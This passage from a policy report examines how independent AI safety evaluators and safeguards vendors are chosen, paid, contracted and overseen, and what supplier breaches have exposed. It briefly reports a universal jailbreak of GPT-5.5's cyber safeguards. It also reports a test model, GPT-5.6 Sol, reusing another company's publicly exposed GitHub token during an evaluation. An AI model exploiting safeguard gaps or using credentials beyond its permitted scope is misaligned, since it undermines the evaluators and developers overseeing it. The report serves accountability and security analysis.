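The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so few employees with a complaint about their managers will want to get in touch.

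Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having unverified claims published, and Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

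OpenAI has told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Still, thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was meant to be a main purpose of embedding.

OpenAI also recently fired three safety employees. One, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who saw them will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back.

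According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might one day be for sale has a financial reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers, even if it never charges for an evaluation.

### What could METR publish?

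METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on work inside Anthropic, gives some evidence of how these terms operate. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

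Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would like to see evidence of how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment on the question where outside checking matters most. METR reduces the problem by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

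The access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is better evidence of independence than any contract term, but it is mild and doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

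An evaluator can also gain some protection by reporting on several companies at once. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-level publication. But METR cautions that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a reform of this system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

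They randomly assigned 473 plants to two groups of roughly equal size. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant couldn't withhold it.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks, usually without the auditors knowing which ones.
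- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The same auditing firms reported more honestly at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

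The experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of each change, since the treated plants got the whole package. A simple calculation shows why the parts should work together. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $3 million a year, and an honest but harsh report lowers its chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. The report then costs it an expected $600,000. If a pool pays the fee and someone other than the developer picks the next evaluator, that cost disappears. Back-checks alone can also work, but they need severe penalties. If the developer keeps control and an outsider rechecks 20% of reports, an evaluator caught being dishonest must lose at least $3 million, the value of its whole annual contract, for honesty to be the better financial choice.

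The diagnosis applies fairly well to AI. Faculty, like the Gujarati auditors under the old system, works for a client that selected it, pays it and can decline to renew its contract. This doesn't prove that Faculty will bias its findings in the client's favor. The Gujarati auditors had years of poor incentives and little supervision, while AI evaluators publish under their own names to a critical audience. But those auditors also had professional reputations, so the experiment is a good reason not to rely on reputation alone.

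The remedy is harder to copy because random assignment needs auditors who can replace each other, and each subject has only a few capable evaluators. A hacking specialist should not run a biology test. A pool could instead rotate evaluators within a subject or let an independent board choose them. But if a subject had only two candidates, each would know even under rotation that it would soon assess the same developer again.

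A second evaluator can back-check a benchmark result by rerunning the test with the same model and settings, but can't do the same for a judgment about a company's culture or about whether ambiguous evidence means that a threshold has been crossed. Two honest evaluators may disagree on such judgments, so paying evaluators for agreement with a back-check could reward guessing the other's opinion. Each back-check also reveals the developer's secrets to another group of outsiders.

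The most important difference is that Gujarat's regulator had the legal power to demand an audit and punish a plant that broke the limits. If a central fund paid METR and SecureBio, Anthropic or OpenAI could still refuse them access. Pooled funding would address evaluators' dependence on developers for payment, but they would also need a right of access to stop depending on developers' permission.

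### AVERI's proposals

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank co-founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditing of AI developers to become universal. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit is a much larger job than a capability evaluation, and the auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

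AVERI's closest equivalent to the back-checks is a body that would oversee the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit companies' finances. Brundage's AI version could pay more than government does, to attract specialists, but would be accountable to the public and could impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In financial auditing, though, companies still choose and pay their auditors, so such a board would make a dishonest report riskier but wouldn't remove the incentive to write one.

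AVERI also wants a stricter standard than AEF-1, which its staff helped to write and which it regards as a "bronze standard". The stricter one would cover when auditors should learn about training and how to protect what they see. AVERI suggests that insurers could charge audited developers less, governments could require their suppliers to be audited, and legal safe harbours could protect auditors whose findings a company doesn't like. Brundage worries that demand growing too quickly would produce many poor audits written to meet deadlines.

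AVERI's funders include non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. No single donor provides most of its money, and it publishes a list of its donors. The conflict of interest is modest for an organisation that mainly proposes standards, but it would matter more if AVERI started grading those companies.

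### Do findings change what developers do?

An independent evaluator can have no effect if the developer ignores its findings. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* with the Belfer Center, the first large quantitative study of what happens after evaluators report a finding. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

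Most findings didn't call for any response. The study classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. It documents some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case of binding action.

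A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that retrained its model after an academic reported a jailbreak, and then announced only "improved robustness", would count as not having responded. The 86% of serious findings with no recorded response may therefore include some that developers acted on.

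Developers have ordinary reasons to leave out the attribution. Details of a fix can help attackers work around it. A developer's own team may have found the flaw first, or the developer may have replaced the model before anyone wrote about it. It may have investigated and honestly concluded that the evaluator was wrong. If developers dealt with half of the 154 findings without saying so, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, but the public record would be the same.

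The study is stronger evidence of whether developers publicly account for problems than of whether they fix them. Outsiders can't tell a developer that fixes problems quietly from one that does nothing, which gives a lazy developer little reason to improve. The sample also includes academic work that no developer requested, so the 86% may not apply to findings from invited evaluators. An embedded evaluator could follow up inside the company and might learn of many unannounced fixes.

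A public response has the opposite weakness, because the fix may not work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) discusses the universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so it couldn't confirm the fix. OpenAI's response might well still count as a good one under the Belfer definition.

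Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for access, response, remedy, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs and transport. Follow-up testing probably takes the least effort of these, because an evaluator that has already built an attack can rerun it in far less time than it took to find, as long as the developer gives the evaluator access again.

### What do laws and voluntary codes require?

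Kokotajlo proposes to address the imbalance of power with a legal mandate that requires outside evaluations and sets how extensive they must be. Existing rules and proposals vary considerably in how close they come to this.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
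| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state certify models, and certified developers gain a defence in some lawsuits | Bill, described here as introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing covered audits | Bill, described here as introduced in 2025, with enrolment from 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign, published July 2025 |
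| Federal FRONTIER Act | Larger developers undergo an annual independent compliance audit | Bill, under discussion in July 2026 |
| White House accord | Signatories work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |

California's SB 53 only requires disclosure. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that fact.

The 2025 text of SB 813 would make certification voluntary but give certified developers an easier defense if someone sued over harm their models had caused. The certifying bodies could compete for developers' business, which would recreate the Gujarat problem unless the state withdrew its approval from lenient certifiers. AB 1405 would have the state keep a register of auditors and let people report misconduct by those on it, but no developer would have to hire an auditor.

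According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories go further than the Act requires by committing to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter because there are so few evaluators.

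The FRONTIER Act would go furthest of these. It would sort companies into three tiers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. All would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Larger companies would also have to follow a published safety framework and have their compliance independently audited every year, and the largest would face an additional auditing regime.

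The White House accord is the weakest in legal terms, since nobody can sue a company for breaking it, but it has already had some effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when announcing its four assessors, according to ITPro. Tom's Guide notes, however, that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

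A legal duty to have an audit would stop a developer from abandoning outside evaluation after a harsh review, but the developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. The EU code and the White House accord both let the developer choose its evaluator, and it seems SB 813 would too. A law that copied Gujarat would also have to take that choice away.

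## How does a developer select, contract with and check a vendor?

Laws and voluntary codes leave most contract terms to the developer and its vendors. The developer has the most influence over those terms before it signs, while it can still choose another vendor.

A developer should start by stating precisely what problem it needs to solve. A request for "better fraud detection" is too vague, because it could mean identity checks, a threat feed or more reviewers. "People we banned are back within a week" is specific enough to point to a vendor that can recognise a returning face or device. The developer should also state what the vendor will need access to, because that determines how thorough the security review must be. At Anthropic, the manager who selects safeguards vendors also coordinates security and data governance reviews for those that handle sensitive content or get sensitive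 access to models.

### Trials on the developer's own cases

A vendor's advertised accuracy comes from other companies' users, so the developer needs a trial on its own cases.

| Category | Trial material | What to measure | How the trial can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User verification | Known fraud cases mixed with honest applicants | False acceptances and false rejections | The known cases are the ones the old system caught |
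| Threat intelligence | Past incidents the developer never published | What the vendor knew, and when | The vendor may have learned of them since |
| Process outsourcing | A sample labelled by the developer's experts | Precision and recall, by language and type of case | The vendor may use its best reviewers |
| Capability evaluation | A known result on a released model | Whether the evaluator reproduces it and can explain any difference | Repeating an old result is easier than finding a new problem |

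A developer often can't test a new vendor on old verification cases, because the previous vendor holds the images and users supplied their passports for a different purpose. The developer can instead run the new check alongside the old one for users who agree, and pay a testing laboratory to try to fool the new check. If about 149 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be reasonably confident that the false acceptance rate is below 2%. A trial with only 20 fakes would establish little.

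A developer choosing a threat intelligence vendor should ask for dated records showing what the vendor knew about past incidents before they became public. Any vendor can now describe GTG-1002, for example, because Anthropic has published a report on it. The developer should also count how many incidents each candidate would add to its existing feeds. If one candidate knew about 12 of 40 past incidents but the feeds had already covered 10 of them, it would have added two. A candidate that knew about seven, six of them new, is probably the better purchase.

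Testing firms on a labelled sample distinguishes good reviewers from bad ones, but it can't reliably show which of two similar firms is better. If the sample contains 100 violations and two firms find 80 and 85 of them, the difference could easily be chance. The developer should repeat the test a few months into the contract, when the firm's ordinary staff are doing the work.

An evaluator can show its competence by rerunning a published test on a model already on sale, so the developer doesn't have to give it access to an unreleased one. This works only if the original evaluator disclosed enough detail, which is one reason ISED wants evaluators to make replication possible. The developer could also include a broken task to see whether the evaluator notices. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a template for reporting on AI evaluations, covers other things worth asking about, including the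 evaluator's expertise, conflicts of interest and how it is paid.

A trial to choose an evaluator shouldn't use the model whose release is at stake. If a developer asks three evaluators to test its new model and hires the one with the mildest findings, it may have picked the most lenient evaluator.

### What have suppliers leaked?

The US standards institute NIST covers supply-chain risk in its Cybersecurity Framework, revised in 2024. Under the framework, organisations should rank suppliers by how critical they are, investigate them before signing, write security requirements into contracts, include them in incident planning, and plan for what happens after the contract ends. The framework applies to any industry, and recent leaks at AI developers' suppliers show why each step matters.

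Mixpanel, an analytics company with no role in safeguards, recorded how people used the website for OpenAI's API. In November 2025 hackers got into some of its systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account IDs, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). They did not get chats, passwords, API keys or government IDs, but a list of OpenAI account holders is still useful for phishing. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for all of them.

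The 2026 cases are more serious. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. The hackers may have obtained details of how Mercor's clients train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* says that Meta has paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and that Mercor would not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data.

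Some of the stolen information seems to have helped outsiders reach an unreleased model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a few people in a private Discord chat were using it on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

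If Bloomberg's account is right, a flaw in free software exposed one supplier's data, which helped people misuse access granted through another supplier. A reviewer who assesses each vendor's security separately would probably miss this connection. The reviewer also needs to ask what a vendor's files reveal about the developer's systems, such as how the developer names or stores unreleased models.

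David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a Mythos leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. Even if 2,000 people had access and each had only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%.

### Which terms suit which vendor?

Many terms that protect a developer in one category do damage in another.

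| Term | Where it helps | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer dictates how the vendor decides | Review, where consistency matters | Evaluation, where dictated conclusions are worthless as evidence |
| Payment depends on results | Review, if the measure is accuracy on known cases | Evaluation, if a favourable finding pays better |
| The vendor deletes data quickly | Identity documents | Evaluation, where someone may need to investigate an old run |
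| The vendor may reuse what it learns | Threat intelligence, where one client's attacker may target another | Evaluation of unreleased models, and review of private conversations |
| The developer approves publication | Review, which involves users' conversations | Evaluation, where the developer could suppress a bad result |

**Data ownership and retention.** The contract should distinguish the developer's data from what the vendor makes with it. An outsourcing firm's labels should belong to the developer, which will need them to train classifiers or brief a new firm. An evaluator needs to keep its own test questions, or it would have to write new ones for every client. OpenAI's published contract excerpts let evaluators use their work for non-commercial research, subject to approval. That is useful to an academic but doesn't clearly let an evaluator sell another company a test it developed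 for OpenAI.

**Subcontractors.** NIST's longer guide to supply-chain security recommends passing security requirements down to a supplier's own suppliers. A developer can also demand notice of new subcontractors and a right to object, but neither term would have covered LiteLLM, because Mercor could use it without signing a contract. The developer therefore also needs a list of the software each vendor depends on. With that list, the developer can find out within minutes which vendors to call when a widely used tool is compromised.

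**Service levels.** Verification and review vendors can accept targets for error rates and turnaround time. Targets for a threat intelligence vendor could cover false alarms and how quickly its analysts answer questions. A developer that hires an evaluator should accept obligations of its own, such as providing a minimum testing period and a working copy of the model. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, including its tools and safeguards. A contract could therefore require the developer to disclose any changes it makes to the model after the test.

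The contract needs one deadline for warning the developer of an incident and another for identifying the people affected, even if the vendor has to correct the list later. OpenAI says that Mixpanel discovered an intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but didn't share the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days later. OpenAI published its notice the next day. A single deadline for notice wouldn't have prevented this delay, because a vendor can meet it with a vague warning.

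Confidentiality terms can also block warnings. OpenAI's contract excerpts treat an evaluator's work product as confidential. Read literally, they might prevent an evaluator that finds a fault while testing OpenAI's model from warning its other clients without permission. The contract should explicitly allow such warnings.

A security certificate shows that a vendor met a standard at its last check. Audit rights that cover logs let the developer see who has opened its users' files since then. The developer can reasonably inspect almost everything about an outsourcing firm's work. It should inspect an evaluator's security and test environment but leave its draft conclusions alone.

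**Liability.** Commercial contracts often cap a vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a verification vendor that charges $400,000 a year leaks 70,000 passports. If helping each victim costs $30, the total is $2.1 million, and the cap would cover less than a fifth of it. A higher cap for data breaches is worth paying for, but unlimited liability would drive small nonprofits out of evaluation and leave the work to large consultancies with more conflicts of interest. A fairer contract would assign each risk to whoever controls it. For example, the evaluator would be responsible for isolating the network, and the developer for the instructions it gives the model.

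**Publication rights.** The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) distinguishes several arrangements in a questionnaire for AI companies. The most independent lets evaluators publish after the model's release without anyone's approval. In another, the company reviews the report first and may redact it. In a third, the company promises to publish the evaluator's report unredacted alongside its own, which is valuable because the company commits before it knows the results.

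OpenAI's excerpts are relatively restrictive. They also make the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to tell readers what restrictions it accepted. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people may still be using the model by then.

**Limits on model access.** OpenAI has promised to review outside testing, including how the parties agree on scope and handle credentials. The UK AI Security Institute's July test shows why both need to be set out in detail. The institute named the networks that models were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how the models were allowed to use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol then reused a GitHub access token that another company's model had left in public view. A contract that only required the evaluator to protect its own client's credentials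 wouldn't have covered that token.

### A right to check old tests

If an evaluator discovers in July that its test environment has had a fault since January, each client will want to know whether the fault affected its own tests. The commentary in SC Media, written after the Irregular incidents, proposes three contract terms to ensure the evaluator can answer.

- **A record of every run.** It would include the date, the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the infrastructure, and where to find the stored evidence.
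- **Notice of faults in shared infrastructure.** The evaluator would have to warn every client whose runs passed through a faulty configuration, even if it found the fault during someone else's test.
- **Retrospective mapping.** A client could ask the evaluator to compare all its past runs with the faulty configuration and return a list of those affected.

Contracts usually require a vendor to notify a client only when something happens to that client's data or during that client's test. Under those terms, Irregular might have had no duty to tell OpenAI about a problem that Anthropic had found. Irregular did warn its other clients, but a client shouldn't have to rely on a vendor's goodwill for such warnings.

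The records would also have made Anthropic's investigation easier. Its first search missed the January incident, but if Irregular had provided a list of every run in the affected environments, Anthropic would probably have noticed that some transcripts were missing.

The proposal works only if the record describes the actual set-up. A record copied from the plan for Irregular's tests would have wrongly listed them as offline. The evaluator should therefore include the result of its connection check and store the record somewhere the model can't alter.

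How long a vendor keeps its records also matters. A vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost the January records long before Anthropic raised the alarm in July. But developers want evaluators to delete the outputs of unreleased models quickly. The two parties can resolve most of this conflict by keeping the configuration record for years and the transcripts for a shorter time. The developer could still learn that a fault had affected a run, though perhaps not what the model had done.

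The duty would cover only "material" defects, and the parties could disagree about which defects are material. The limit is reasonable, since clients would soon ignore a vendor that reported every bug, but the contract should name the obvious cases, such as unexpected internet access.

The same right would be useful with other vendors. If a verification company discovers that its liveness check missed a particular deepfake tool for two months, its clients need to know who passed during that time. If an outsourcing firm catches a reviewer clearing cases without reading them, the developer needs a list of that reviewer's decisions.

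### Granting access and monitoring the work

The Mythos case suggests that an unreleased model shouldn't be available to anyone who can guess its location, and that a contractor's login should open only what that contractor's task requires. Each person should have a separate account with an expiry date. If 12 people share one login, the developer can't tell who leaked it or remove one person without interrupting the others.

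A developer should monitor both how well vendors perform and how they use their access. If an evaluator's account suddenly starts sending requests at night from a new country, the developer should call the evaluator, although the evaluator may just have hired someone there. In Anthropic's job posting, the vendor manager monitors both performance and usage.

The developer should also repeat its trial regularly with new cases. A verification vendor may update its face-matching software, or an outsourcing firm may replace half its reviewers, without any change to the contract. Old test cases also become less useful over time because the vendor learns them. If the vendor is an evaluator, the developer should check whether it ran the agreed tests under the agreed conditions and whether its report contains factual errors. The developer shouldn't score an evaluator on how often it agrees with the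 developer.

### Renewal and exit

A developer can drop an outsourcing firm for inaccurate decisions, but dropping an evaluator after a harsh report looks like retaliation, even if the evaluator was also slow and expensive. As a precaution, the developer can agree in advance on the reasons for not renewing the contract, or leave the decision to someone outside the team whose model failed the test.

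Leaving a vendor is easier if the developer has planned for it. OpenAI could remove Mixpanel quickly because analytics wasn't essential to its service, but suspending the only firm that reviews flagged conversations in Indonesian would create a backlog within hours. A developer can keep a second firm trained by sending it a small share of the cases. This costs more, but the second firm can take the rest if the developer suspends the first.

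The contract should also specify what each side keeps when it ends. A developer leaving a verification vendor needs the record of who passed, or it may have to ask every user to verify again. A threat intelligence customer needs to know whether it can keep using old indicators after its subscription ends. Outsourcing firms should return guidelines and labelled cases, then delete their copies.

Vendors go on to work for other clients after a contract ends. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese AI developers as clients. This isn't wrong in itself, but Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic would presumably want its confidentiality terms to outlast the contract and to restrict the vendor from moving staff directly from its projects to a competitor's.

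The last job is to revoke every login and key, as the second attack on LiteLLM's users shows. In May 2026 LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and released a version that stole passwords. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach.

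## When is it better to buy a safeguards function, build it or share it?

A developer that drops a vendor can hire another, do the work itself, or share it with other developers. Economists have studied the choice between buying and building since the 1930s, mostly for factories and public services. Their arguments apply to some kinds of safeguards work much better than others.

### The cost of using a market

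*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because buying from others has costs besides the price. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this by signing one contract under which the employee follows instructions within agreed limits. A firm keeps growing until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it. Coase expected internal costs to rise faster when the tasks are dissimilar, as passport checks, undercover research and biology tests would be for a developer that ran all three itself.

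The visible costs of buying safeguards work include the vendors' fees and the salaries of staff who manage the vendors. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year for a manager to select its safeguards vendors and handle their contracts.

Coase also noticed that the longer a service contract runs, the less the buyer can say in advance about what it will want. The contract therefore sets only the limits of the work, and the buyer decides the details later. He thought that when a buyer directs the work in this way, the relationship could amount to a "firm". By that test, outsourced reviewers are closer to employees than to ordinary suppliers, because the developer rewrites their guideline whenever a new kind of scam appears. The developer already bears much of the cost of managing them, so outsourcing saves it less than the difference in hourly rates.

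Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), adds a distinction between generic and specific assets. Markets work well for generic assets, which are just as useful to another customer. A specific asset is built for one relationship, so the two sides come to depend on each other. No contract covers everything, and when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, either side may exploit that dependence. Doing the work in-house then becomes more attractive.

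A document check is fairly generic, since the vendor can sell the same one to a bank. A reviewer's two years of experience with one developer's policies is more specific to that developer, as is software built to test its unreleased model. If a new jailbreak spreads over a weekend, the developer can move its employees onto the problem immediately, but a vendor may first want to negotiate pay for the extra hours.

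Williamson warns that transaction costs are everywhere, so people can use them to explain any arrangement after the fact. A cost matters to the choice only if it differs between the options. For example, contractors and employees could both leak an unreleased model, so that risk counts against buying only to the extent that contractors are more likely to do it.

### When do contractors cut the wrong costs?

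Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own staff. In their model, whoever runs the service can put effort into improving quality or into reducing cost, which tends to reduce quality too. The contract can't fully specify quality, so a contractor can make any cut the contract doesn't forbid and keep the whole saving. An employee needs the government's approval to make a cut, so the harm to quality is subtracted from the saving, and the employee receives at most half of the remainder.

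Here is an invented example with a firm that reviews flagged conversations:

| | Use less experienced reviewers | Sort the queue more efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Harm from lower quality | $40,000 | None |
| Effort needed to make the change | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Overall effect | Loss of $10,000 | Gain of $15,000 |
| What a contractor gains | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| What an employee gains | $5,000 at most, less than the effort | $17,500 at most, less than the effort |

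The contractor makes both the useful change and the harmful one, while the employee makes neither. Contractors are therefore usually cheaper, but their quality can be better or worse. They also have a stronger incentive to improve quality, as long as the buyer will pay for the improvement.

Hart and colleagues apply the model to several public services. Contractors should collect rubbish, because careless work does little damage. They should also build weapons, because the buyer can specify and test performance and because new designs are very valuable. Prisons are a harder case, since an operator can save money by hiring poorly qualified guards, and no contract can describe every situation in which a guard may use force. In a 1995 census, only four of 88 private American prisons were maximum security. Governments should conduct foreign policy themselves, because their aims change with events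 and they would have to pay a contractor for each renegotiation.

User verification is well suited to buying. A developer can pay a laboratory to attack the check and measure how often it fails. The developer also needs a vendor that keeps up with new deepfake tools. Review of flagged content is riskier to outsource. Test items with known answers can measure reviewers' accuracy, but they don't easily show whether a tired reviewer will bother to escalate something strange. A developer should decide for itself what counts as misuse, since the answer changes with every new model and every new abuse.

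Hart and colleagues mostly assume a government that cares about all the harm low quality does to the public, and this assumption fits AI developers badly. When a developer misses a scam, most of the loss falls on the victim, so the developer's managers may approve cost cuts that such a government would refuse. Moving review in-house removes the contractor's incentive to save money at the expense of quality, but the developer still has the same incentive.

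### How many checks justify an in-house system?

Cost is easiest to compare for user verification, because vendors charge by the check. Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of an in-house system, *c* its cost per check, and *p* the vendor's price per check. For *Q* checks a year, buying costs *pQ* and building costs *F* + *cQ*. The two are equal at the break-even volume:

Q = F / (p − c)

Suppose an in-house system costs $2.4 million a year plus $0.40 per check, and a vendor charges $2.00 per check. The in-house system saves $1.60 on each check, so the break-even volume is $2.4 million ÷ $1.60, or 1.5 million checks a year. A developer that needs fewer checks than that should buy from the vendor.

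A difference in breach risk between the two options changes the result. If using the vendor adds a 2% yearly chance of a leak that would cost $20 million, the extra expected loss is $0.4 million a year. That reduces the fixed cost that savings from building must cover to $2.0 million, and the break-even volume to 1.25 million. If the in-house system adds the same risk instead, the break-even volume rises to 1.75 million. Vendors argue that in-house systems are more likely to leak. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* promotes storing the data for customers so that it never touches the customers' own systems.

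Building looks less attractive at published prices than at the invented ones. Stripe, the payments company, charges $1.50 to check a document and a selfie. Didit, a smaller verification company, lists $0.33 for a full check: $0.15 for the document, $0.10 for liveness, $0.05 for the face match and $0.03 for device and IP address analysis. The table keeps the invented fixed cost of $2.4 million.

| Vendor's price | In-house cost per check | Break-even checks per year |
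|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (illustrative) | $0.40 | 1.5 million |
| $1.50 (Stripe's list price) | $0.40 | 2.2 million |
| $0.75 (Stripe's price with an assumed 50% discount) | $0.40 | 6.9 million |
| $0.33 (Didit's list price) | $0.40 | None, as buying is always cheaper |
| $0.33 (Didit's list price) | $0.10 | 10.4 million |

The discount matters because large customers rarely pay the list price. Veriff's *Plans & Pricing* offers volume discounts and recommends a custom plan for businesses with more than 5,000 checks a month, or 60,000 a year. A developer near break-even runs far more checks than that. As its volume grows, the price it pays per check falls, which raises the break-even volume.

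An in-house check could cost well below $0.40, because a developer can buy the components separately. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges 1.5 cents for a liveness check, falling to 1 cent at high volumes, and about a tenth of a cent to compare faces, according to its *Amazon Rekognition pricing*. Those prices exclude document checks and the staff who handle difficult cases, which probably make up most of the cost.

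The fixed cost of $2.4 million is the least certain number and may be too low. It would pay for about nine people at the midpoint of the salary Anthropic offered its vendor manager. They would have to match vendors such as Stripe, which uses machine learning, automated rules and human reviewers to check hundreds of types of document, according to Stripe's *Verification checks*. Veriff claims to support more than 12,500 types. If the fixed cost were twice as high, the break-even volume would also double.

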